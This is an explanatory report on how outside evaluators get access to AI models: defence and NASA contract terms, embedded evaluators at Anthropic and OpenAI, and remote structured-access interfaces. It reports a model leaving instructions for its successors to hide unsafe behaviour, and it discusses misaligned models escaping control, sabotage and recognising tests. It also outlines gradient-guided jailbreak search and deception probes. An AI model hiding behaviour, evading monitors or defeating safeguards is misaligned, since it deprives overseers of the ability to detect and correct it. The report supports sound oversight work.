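### How NASA gets its contractors' code

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Program, a standing organisation in Fairmont, West Virginia, examines the software of the agency's most critical missions. NASA pays for its core work from an agency budget, so the projects under review cannot cut its funding. Under the agency's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, a project manager must obtain electronic access to the developers' source code and give the IV&V team the code, documents and data it needs for its analysis. The manager must also respond to each problem the team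 reports and track it until it is resolved. The Huawei centre's examiners in Banbury had no such arrangement and could not compel repairs to the faults they found.

The project manager can pass on only what the contract obliges the developer to supply. Under the basic form of FAR 52.227-14, a contractor may withhold privately developed software and provide only a description of what it does and how it fits with other parts. To get the code, an agency must add an optional paragraph, Alternate III, which lets it require delivery with restricted rights. The government may then disclose the code to support service contractors, such as those working for the IV&V Program. Another optional paragraph, Alternate V, lets the government inspect withheld material at the contractor's premises, either to check that the restriction is justified or to evaluate the work. If the contractor shows that a particular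 inspector has a conflict of interest, the government must send someone else.

Project files contain prices, schedules and business plans as well as code. NASA once faced the prospect of each service firm signing a separate agreement with each company whose files it handled, which could mean 300 agreements for 30 companies and ten service firms. In 2005 NASA adopted two clauses meant to avoid this. Under 1852.237-73, *Release of Sensitive Information*, a company that bids for or performs a NASA contract agrees in advance that NASA may show the company's sensitive information to service providers. Under 1852.237-72, *Access to Sensitive Information*, the service provider promises to protect it. The 30 companies and ten firms then need only their 40 existing contracts with NASA.

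Clause 1852.237-72 goes into more practical detail than the defence clause. The service provider may give information only to employees who need it for the work, and must train them, obtain a written affirmation from each, and monitor their compliance. It must also follow a plan for avoiding conflicts of interest, which forms part of its contract. It reports breaches to NASA's contracting officer, so the owner depends more on NASA to act than under the defence rule, which gives the owner a direct right to sue.

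### A review from request to report

Suppose the Space Force buys a weather satellite. Years earlier, the builder used its own money to write the flight software module that keeps the satellite pointed at the Earth. The builder's offer lists the module as restricted-rights software, and the contract requires the builder to deliver the source code six months before launch.

The program office hires a small IV&V firm to advise it on whether the software is safe to fly. The firm has no ties to the builder, its direct subcontractors or their competitors, its staff hold the necessary clearances, and its contract contains the secrecy clause. The firm asks the program office for the module's source code, build instructions and test records, which the office already has or can demand under the builder's contract. The builder therefore does not choose what the reviewers read, as long as someone listed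 the right items before the award.

The files arrive with the restricted-rights legend. The firm binds its engineers to secrecy, gives them access and makes sure the builder learns of the access within 30 days. The builder asks for a nondisclosure agreement, and the firm signs one that repeats the clause. The engineers then want to run the module on 20 computers at once to simulate thousands of orbits. Restricted rights allow use on only one computer at a time, so unless the program office has already negotiated an exception, it must ask the builder for one.

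The engineers also compile the source code and compare the result with the file that will fly. If the two differ, the quickest way to find out why is to disassemble the flight file, or take it apart. The government is not allowed to let a support contractor disassemble restricted software "for any other purpose", and the wording leaves it unclear whether the review itself is a permitted purpose. The department's standard nondisclosure agreement, used for recipients whose contracts lack the secrecy clause, bans disassembly outright. A careful program office would also settle this in the original contract.

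Suppose the engineers find that the module loses its orientation if a star sensor restarts during a manoeuvre. They write a main report, which describes the fault and its consequences without quoting code, and a marked annex with the relevant lines. The government has unlimited rights in studies that a contract specifically calls for, so it can publish the main report if nothing in it is classified or protected for another reason. The builder's restrictions still apply to the annex. Afterwards the builder wants proof that the firm has deleted its copies. The standard agreement sets a deadline of 30 days after it ends, but the 2025 secrecy clause doesn't, and the firm doesn't have to accept one in its agreement with the builder.

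### When the contract is silent

In its annual report for fiscal year 2021, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reported that the Defense Department was storing highly sensitive data, some of it classified, on commercial clouds. The contracts did not allow the department to independently test the vendors' infrastructure, so it could not fully assess the security of its own data. The office called for current and future contracts to permit independent tests that imitate real attackers.

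The government in this case was the vendors' customer and had cleared specialists and a very large budget, but it had bought a commercial service on terms that denied the testers access. A language model that runs on its developer's servers is very similar to such a service.

### Evaluators without a buyer

When the government buys an AI model, most of the rights described above do not apply. A model that the developer licenses to the public would normally count as commercial software, even if it needs minor changes for government use. The Department of War tells its officials to buy such software under the same licence as ordinary customers. Officials may not require a vendor to supply technical information that it doesn't customarily give the public, apart from documentation of changes the government paid for. They may negotiate for more, but a department that is one of many customers has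 much less bargaining power than the only buyer of a missile.

The definitions also fit AI poorly. The defence clauses define a computer program as a set of instructions, and a computer database as a collection of recorded data that a computer can process. Weights resemble a database because they are numbers that a program reads, but they also come close to the definition of software because nobody could recreate the system without them. This matters because the one-computer limit applies to restricted software and not to limited-rights data. Activations do not exist until someone runs the model, so no list of existing files would include them. A useful AI contract would have to name the weights, the training records, and the operations that an evaluator may perform.

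Most evaluators are not working on behalf of a buyer. They sign a nondisclosure agreement directly with the developer, which can choose the evaluator, propose any terms and decline to proceed if the evaluator objects. Under the defence rule, the owner of the secret does not have this control, because the government selects the reviewer and receives the report, and the regulation limits the terms of the agreement. Using the standard agreement without a third party in the government's role would protect the developer's secrets but lose most of the evaluator's independence.

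Another weakness of nondisclosure agreements is that the threat of a lawsuit protects an owner only up to what the other side can pay. A firm that leaks a satellite module might survive the damages or have insurance that covers them. A small nonprofit evaluator could never compensate a developer for stolen weights, so no sensible developer would hand them over under a nondisclosure agreement alone. These agreements suit information whose loss would be harmful but bearable, such as test results or a description of the safeguards.

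Large customers could take over part of the government's role. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical functions must give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit, and the bank may appoint an outside party to use them. A bank that relied on a language model for such a function could in principle send an evaluator to the developer. However, lawmakers had cyberattacks and outages in mind, and a developer would probably argue that the right to audit its service does not cover its training records.

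The inspection right in Alternate V may be the easiest of these contract terms to apply to AI, because the secret stays on its owner's premises. A developer unwilling to send its weights to an evaluator could agree in advance to let a qualified evaluator examine them at the developer's offices, and to accept a different evaluator if it can show that the first has a conflict of interest. Someone with enough bargaining power would still have to get that term into the contract.

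## Placing evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works in the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, for weeks or longer. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would host such evaluators, although no customer had the bargaining power to demand it.

Both companies were under pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay proposing embedded evaluators as a first step towards moderating the pace of AI development, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September, and Boise State Public Radio reports that he spoke of "employee-like access". Much of the later argument has been about how closely each arrangement matches those statements.

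### What a colleague can find

Visiting evaluators test what the developer shows them, and the developer can only show what it already knows is relevant. An evaluator who works among the staff can come across things that nobody thought to show. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring software failed on one group of machines last weekend. An evaluator working elsewhere would not know to ask for that weekend's records, but one who worked alongside the engineer could look them up the same afternoon.

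Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise inside the company, often long before a release. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might start running somewhere the developer does not control, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Evaluators cannot learn by prompting a model whether monitoring covers every place it runs, or how staff respond to an alarm.

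OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Evaluators could search for such messages in the training records, but might never suspect they existed if they had access only to the finished model.

METR set out the access it wants in an October 2026 proposal for "alignment assessments", broad surveys of the worst things a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. An agent is a system in which a model carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically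 have". That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. Reuters reports that METR also wants private interviews with staff.

OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that access to internal resources lets evaluators "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". A developer cannot prepare the right files for a visiting evaluator to find a failure it has not anticipated.

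Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks to detect risks before they affect the public, according to Infobae. The comparison works well for secrecy, since resident examiners read loan files and trading records that a bank would never show a competitor, and the public sees little of what they write. But the examiners work for the state, the law entitles them to the bank's records, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff work at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. American regulators also rotate the lead examiners of large banks every few years because people who share an office with the staff they examine may come to share their views, and embedded AI evaluators run the same risk.

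### From reading documents to working on site

Embedding grew out of several years of more distant arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that by default the company gave evaluators models it intended to release, and provided deeper access only when a test required it. Before releasing GPT-5, for example, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints and selected results from its own tests, and let several organisations read the model's raw reasoning.

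Some experiments are too large for most outsiders to run. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them by fine-tuning. Few organisations outside the major developers had the computers and expertise to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked outside evaluators, including METR, to criticise the method over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Letting evaluators work on the developer's own machines is one way for them to run such experiments themselves, rather than only comment on the developer's.

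METR got closer access in October 2025, when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly work against the people using it. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on this private evidence. It was now checking the company's reasoning as well as its model, although Anthropic still chose which documents to share.

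METR has since repeated the exercise, publishing reviews in March, May, October and November 2026. The last two each covered a single section of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of AI that automates research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. METR could therefore examine systems that the public might not see for months, and put similar questions to rival companies. It also held confidential information from four competitors at once.

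A METR staff member had meanwhile spent three weeks testing part of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. METR's work at OpenAI was still remote in June. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) to query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from the spring pilot.

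From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each had one researcher on site at OpenAI to test the company's internal monitoring. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises".

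A laptop that stays in the building makes it hard to take files away. An escort can keep a visitor away from off-limits rooms and screens, but may also make employees more careful about what they say.

The Hugging Face investigation that summer, into the most serious incident to date, was shorter. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. Charnock and colleagues recommend 20 business days even for black-box access, but the monitoring exercise lasted about 16 and the Hugging Face investigation six.

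### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators, Reuters reports. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is its only member so far. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face.

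Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae, Anthropic employees are allowed to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This permission may matter more than the computers, because an engineer can mention something odd to METR without first checking whether that is allowed.

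Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. The first two exclusions should rarely get in the way of a safety assessment, but the third could matter more. An evaluator who can read a model's activations freely can tell how many layers it has and how wide they are. If Anthropic applies the architecture exclusion strictly, METR may have to leave some white-box tests to Anthropic's staff or run them through tools that hide these details.

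Anthropic also has to consider what METR knows about its competitors. The six work under enforceable agreements, and METR keeps its other staff off this work, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Banks and law firms use similar internal barriers when they serve clients with opposing interests. Such a barrier reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but it also prevents the six from asking colleagues outside the group whether they have seen a similar result before.

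### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The common protocols cover a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and "cool off periods". Such periods normally restrict the jobs a person may take afterwards, a safeguard that government clearance lacks. The four organisations have very different access under these protocols.

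Apollo Research's team of six, the largest announced, will spend four months testing four claims in two stages. Two of the claims concern training incentives and internal use. The others concern whether strong tests elicit subversion of the developer and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and the behaviour its monitoring systems flagged, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by thezvi.

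The training records include results from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, that shapes its later behaviour. Apollo can see the rewards and, where they exist, the reasoning traces. To test the claim about incentives, it could look for attempts in which the model evaded a check and still earned a high reward. It could then query a later checkpoint to see whether the model had become more likely to do the same.

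This access covers agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

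METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and see transcripts of the model's attempts and records of what the monitoring flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that run. If it found a suspicious transcript, for instance, it could check whether the monitoring had caught it and then try to reproduce the behaviour with a checkpoint from the same stage. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

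Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of working conditions. Transluce's staff will have temporary workspace on site and use OpenAI's devices. They can query a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents, which set out the company's argument that a system is safe. They may bring some of their own tools. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen for security risks and conflicts of interest.

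Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The six weeks begin in early December, so they include Christmas and New Year. A second assessment of about eight weeks should follow in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, the interpretability company, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals, monitor training runs and fix undesired behaviour. This may be the deepest technical access of the four, and could help evaluators understand a great deal about how a problem develops. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones considers Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

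| Arrangement | Place | Devices | Systems and records | People | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring exercise | On site, accompanied | OpenAI's, kept on site | Internal code and documentation | One researcher each; some technical staff | Three weeks |
| METR and another nonprofit at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | On site, in three visits | – | Records of the incident | Three researchers | Six days |
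| METR at Anthropic | Office space | Anthropic's | Roughly what risk teams use, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Six evaluators; employees may talk to them as colleagues | Since October 2026 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | On site | – | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, rewards, monitoring records | Six evaluators; approved employees | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI, alignment assessment | On site | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | – | – |
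| Transluce at OpenAI | Temporary workspace on site | OpenAI's | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Approved evaluators; researchers who can provide context | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | On site | – | Model internals, training runs | Interpretability researchers | – |

### Why OpenAI limits the access

OpenAI has serious reasons for not treating evaluators as employees. One is that evaluators need only the access relevant to their work. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, told critics that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims. Cleared defence staff are similarly given access on a need-to-know basis, and most employees of a large company don't see everything either.

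Evaluators can also be riskier than employees because they may work with several developers at once, whereas an engineer usually works for one. METR examined internal models at four developers in the same month. Someone who has seen how several companies train their models could tell any of them which methods work best, perhaps unintentionally. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

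It is hard to give evaluators access to only part of OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Conversations about a failed safety test are mixed in with product plans, personnel matters and customers' complaints, and nobody could separate them in advance. Caution also makes sense because OpenAI can widen access in a later pilot but cannot take back what an evaluator has already seen. The company told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

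These reasons justify limits on what evaluators may see, but they are weaker grounds for limiting what evaluators may learn about. Scoped access works well when both sides can state the question beforehand, such as whether a given set of tests would catch deception. The case for embedding evaluators was that the most important problems may be ones nobody has thought to ask about. An evaluator who has no access to Slack and can talk only to approved colleagues is little better placed than a visitor to find those problems. An employee who wants to raise something awkward with Apollo must accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation early on.

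Three researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, and who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, make a similar argument. According to thezvi, they say the new structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They have a grievance, but they also know how the company works. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can request an attestation, in which the company formally confirms something they heard informally. Transluce can also ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused, but this won't reveal records that it never knew to request.

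Anthropic's arrangement suggests that a developer can address some of OpenAI's concerns without such narrow limits, by excluding a few categories of information and separating a small group of evaluators from their colleagues. It began only in October, so it is too early to tell whether secrets will leak. The two companies may also have chosen differently because METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for a year, which gave METR and Anthropic time to learn how the other handled confidential material.

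### Can six people read a company?

Even evaluators with an employee's access are limited by time. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine the records of an attack in which, by METR's count, AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If they had split the items and each read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per item. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports.

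Even a large group of evaluators inside a company can miss serious problems if none of them work in the right part of it. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office, although roughly a hundred federal examiners worked inside the bank. They were far more numerous than AI evaluators and had legal powers that AI evaluators lack, but regulators had placed none of them in that office.

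Embedded evaluators can be useful without reading everything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. One transcript can refute the claim that a model never attempted subversion, so an evaluator with a good lead may need only an afternoon. Confirming the claim is much harder. If an evaluator reads 300 random transcripts and finds no subversion, she can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1% of all transcripts. In an archive of ten million, that could still mean almost 100,000 cases. To lower that limit to one in a million, she would need about three million transcripts, which only software can read.

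AI readers are therefore unavoidable, and their errors carry over into the evaluator's results. People can check a sample of the AI readers' work, for example by planting transcripts with known misbehaviour and counting how many they find. These checks take time, which is a reason to prefer Apollo's four months to six days on site.

Employees can also narrow the search, since someone who worked on a training run may know in which week something went wrong. The case for small teams relies heavily on this help, so that case is stronger at Anthropic, where staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, than at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations at OpenAI seem able to talk to employees.

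Developers can also divide the work among more evaluators. Anthropic, for example, has SecureBio review the chapter on biological weapons and METR review others. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money may not be the main obstacle to larger teams. The assignments still have to cover the right areas. OpenAI's pilots assign evaluators to training incentives, one large training run, alignment tests and model internals, but thezvi points out that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

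## Giving evaluators an interface instead of the model

Embedding evaluators in the developer's office works for a handful of people. An interface could serve hundreds of evaluators anywhere, because they send requests over the internet, the developer's computers run them, and only the answers come back.

Hardly any test requires a person to look at the weights. Evaluators want to run the model, record its activations, and train it a little further to see what changes, and the developer's machines can do all of this on request through an interface. Giving evaluators a copy of the weights would allow the same tests but bring back the risk of theft.

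Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. He points out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Releasing only part of the system works badly. Microsoft researchers released their chatbot DialoGPT, whose replies were sometimes offensive, without the code that produced its text. People who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, while everyone else had nothing usable. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log requests, set quotas and withdraw an operation that turns out to be dangerous.

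### From customers to researchers

Shevlane wrote mostly about ordinary users, and his main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. He also suggested that a researcher could upload a program that analyses a model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Most later proposals build on that suggestion.

To find out which operations researchers needed, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models relied entirely on an API, but none of the 25 on interpretability or the 19 on alignment did. The interpretability and alignment papers used models built by the researchers' own organisations or models with published weights. The sample favours company research, because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five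 AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. Still, seven interviewees, all at universities, said that the models they could access largely determined which projects they took on.

Missing information caused some of the trouble. One author published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed the developer had trained it on human ratings, and later learned that this was wrong.

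Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with five features: more information about each model, output scores with control over sampling, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. They left out reading and changing a model's internals, which they considered too sensitive to offer while the methods were immature. Their proposal would have done little for interpretability researchers, who needed the deepest access. The interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever provide that access. One thought researchers could map a model's workings without seeing the exact numbers, while another expected any such service to reveal the architecture.

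Engineers have since shown that such an interface can work for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project led from Northeastern University, hosts models with published weights, and researchers send it code that reads or edits activations while the model runs. Its main purpose is to spare universities the cost of the hardware, and it doesn't have to keep the weights secret because they are already public.

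### What each operation reveals

| Operation | What the evaluator sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Prompts, and settings for drawing tokens | Replies |
| Output probabilities | A prompt or a text to score | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens, or of tokens the evaluator names |
| Reading activations | Prompts and a choice of layers | Activations, or a statistic computed from them |
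| Changing activations | Prompts and an edit to make at some layer | Replies produced with the edit in place |
| Gradients | Text and a quantity to measure | Gradients, or the prompts that a search using them found |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, sometimes with a custom objective | Access to the altered model |

Even in plain sampling, the temperature setting affects what an evaluator sees. Before drawing a token, the software divides every logit by the temperature, *T*, so a token with logit *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose only two continuations are possible, a harmless one with a logit of 5 and a harmful one with a logit of 2. The model produces the harmful one 4.7% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 0.25% at 0.5, and 18% at 2. If the product runs at 0.5, an evaluator who can raise it to 2 can expect to see the harmful continuation within a few attempts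 instead of several hundred, and can then calculate how often customers would see it.

Output probabilities also help an evaluator judge whether a test is fair. If a model assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test question, it may have seen that question in training, so a correct answer is weak evidence of its ability.

Activations offer evidence about what a model does not do, which is hard to get from sampling. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An evaluator worried that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics could try thousands of conversations and still miss the one that shows it. But if a classifier that reads the activations cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably doesn't represent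 the information it would need to adapt its answers this way. This evidence is imperfect, since the information might be in a form the classifier can't detect.

A probe shows only that some information is present, and the model may never use it. An evaluator can test whether it does with an ablation, in which she sets part of the model's activations to zero, or to their average value, and runs the prompt again. If removing the signal the probe relied on changes the answers, that signal was probably helping to produce them. Bucknall and Trager note that she can do this without seeing the original values, so an interface could allow edits while hiding the activations.

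A gradient-guided search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards starts with a refused request followed by filler text. The software uses gradients to find changes to the filler that are likely to make a forbidden reply more probable, tries the best candidates, and repeats. Casper and colleagues point out that the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers would rarely think of them. The search can run entirely on the developer's machines and return only the successful prompts.

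Fine-tuning through an interface has an advantage over fine-tuning a private copy because the developer already knows which settings work. Casper and colleagues say that finding these settings can take weeks or months. If an evaluator trains the model without them and no dangerous ability appears, she cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or she trained it badly.

### Running the evaluator's code on the developer's machines

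Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when evaluators can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its parameters. It allows every testing method they list that full white-box access allows. It doesn't include training data or internal documents, which evaluators have to request separately.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model deliberately gave wrong answers in a biology test. She plans to train a probe for deception, which she could not do through an interface that returned only replies and probabilities. She first writes her code on a small open model, so she can find errors without using the real one. She doesn't need to know the real model's size, because the code can loop over however many layers the model has.

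Next she assembles 2,000 questions that the model reliably answers correctly. The code tells the model to answer half of them truthfully and half falsely, so she knows which answers are lies. She sends the code and the questions to the developer, whose machines run the model and record its activations at the end of each answer. For each layer, this gives a list of numbers, *h*, for every answer. The code then trains the probe, which multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is a lie:

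*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training adjusts the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* until the probe separates the two groups as well as it can.

Every false answer followed an instruction to lie, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction instead of the deception. The evaluator therefore includes cases in which the instruction appears but the model answers truthfully, and cases in which the model misleads someone during a role-play without being told to lie. Suppose that in these harder cases the probe catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. The code then runs the probe on 1,000 answers from the biology test, and the probe flags 30.

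If every answer were honest, she would expect about 10 flags. If *s* is the share of deceptive answers, then 0.8*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*) = 0.03, which makes *s* about 2.5%, or 25 answers. This estimate assumes that the probe catches spontaneous deception as often as staged deception, which the staged cases cannot show.

The developer sends back the error rates, the estimate and perhaps the 30 flagged answers, and can keep the activations and the probe's coefficients. It would have a reason to withhold even the coefficients, because the probe has one for each activation, so their number would reveal the model's width. But an evaluator who never receives the probe cannot check it on other data or show it to a colleague.

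Even when the weights stay on the server, someone has to check what each result could reveal before returning it. Casper and colleagues say that handing over a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but that certain products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. A cautious developer will sometimes refuse a request that the evaluator thinks is harmless. Casper and colleagues suggest a formal process for settling such disputes, and say that designing an interface that is at once comprehensive, flexible and secure is an open research problem.

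### OpenMined's remote queries

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data, has developed a workflow that puts a person in charge of each release. Its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* starts with the main drawback of an ordinary API, which supports only the queries its builders prepared for. If every evaluator asks something different, the developer has to keep hiring engineers to add functions.

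The US government's statistical research centres already handle unusual questions about confidential data. A vetted researcher enters the building without electronic devices, writes an analysis on a secure computer and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, an employee runs the code and sends the researcher the output. OpenMined keeps the review but doesn't require researchers to travel.

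The owner loads the real data or model onto a server, along with a mock version that has the same structure but invented contents. The evaluator downloads the mock version, writes and debugs her code on it, and submits the code with a question. If the owner approves the code after reading it, the server runs it on the real data or model, and the evaluator downloads the answer.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two pilots. In one, OpenMined worked in 2023 with the French video site Dailymotion and the Christchurch Call, a coalition formed to fight extremist content online after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Dailymotion uploaded a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm had recommended the video. Outside researchers asked whether the algorithm disproportionately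 favoured sexually suggestive videos and found that it did not. They never saw the data, which spared both sides a long legal review.

The result depended on the data that Dailymotion chose to upload and the question it chose to approve. A company in that position can run the code privately before it decides, so it could approve only the questions with flattering answers. Evaluators could discourage this by publishing a list of refused requests.

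The other pilot involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. It tested a way to protect the institute's biology questions and Anthropic's model weights by putting both in a secure enclave that would run only code approved by both sides. Because this was a rehearsal, they used an existing public set of biology questions and GPT-2, a model that OpenAI published in 2019 and that runs on a laptop. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours.

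Beers and Toner conclude that the foundational research is done and that larger models need only significant engineering work, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. The pilot is good evidence that a government and a company can agree on a procedure, but it provides little evidence about the cost for a current model, which is vastly larger than GPT-2. It ran only questions and answers, and the Dailymotion researchers studied records of recommendations, so neither pilot tested whether the workflow can handle activations or gradients.

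### What developers offer

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies. Its *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that gave safety researchers free API use, usually worth $1,000. Anthropic's standard usage policies still applied, so the programme mainly made the ordinary product cheaper. OpenAI sold a public service for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The deepest access on the list went to one person, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Anthropic had given employee-level access. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI published the weights of their best models at the time, so researchers who could afford the hardware needed no interface.

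OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use its next models before release, in addition to its work with testing organisations and government institutes. METR's remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was in effect a small research interface, but METR still received only text from the model.

One defence of this arrangement is that text is the most trustworthy evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the required minimum because its results reflect how the system would behave in use. It also warns that each stronger form of access makes it easier for an auditor to rebuild the system. The claim about faithfulness is less convincing now because models increasingly recognise tests, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out. Black-box tests are still the best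 way to find out what a system does when it doesn't recognise a test.

No developer of a closed frontier model has publicly described an interface that lets outsiders read or change its activations remotely. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's model internals, for example, takes place on site. The academic service for open models suggests that the basic engineering is feasible. The harder obstacles are probably the lack of commercial reward for developers and the security risk. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately work out the weights.

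### The developer still runs the machine

In every version of this approach, the developer decides what evaluators can ask. With a fixed API, it decides in advance by choosing which operations to build, and under OpenMined's workflow, it decides on each question. Individual approval also slows the work. Evaluators usually choose their next question after seeing the last answer, so if each review takes two working days, an evaluator can ask ten questions one after another in 20 working days, or two in a week. OpenMined allows automatic approval, which would speed up routine requests but not the unusual ones its system is meant to permit.

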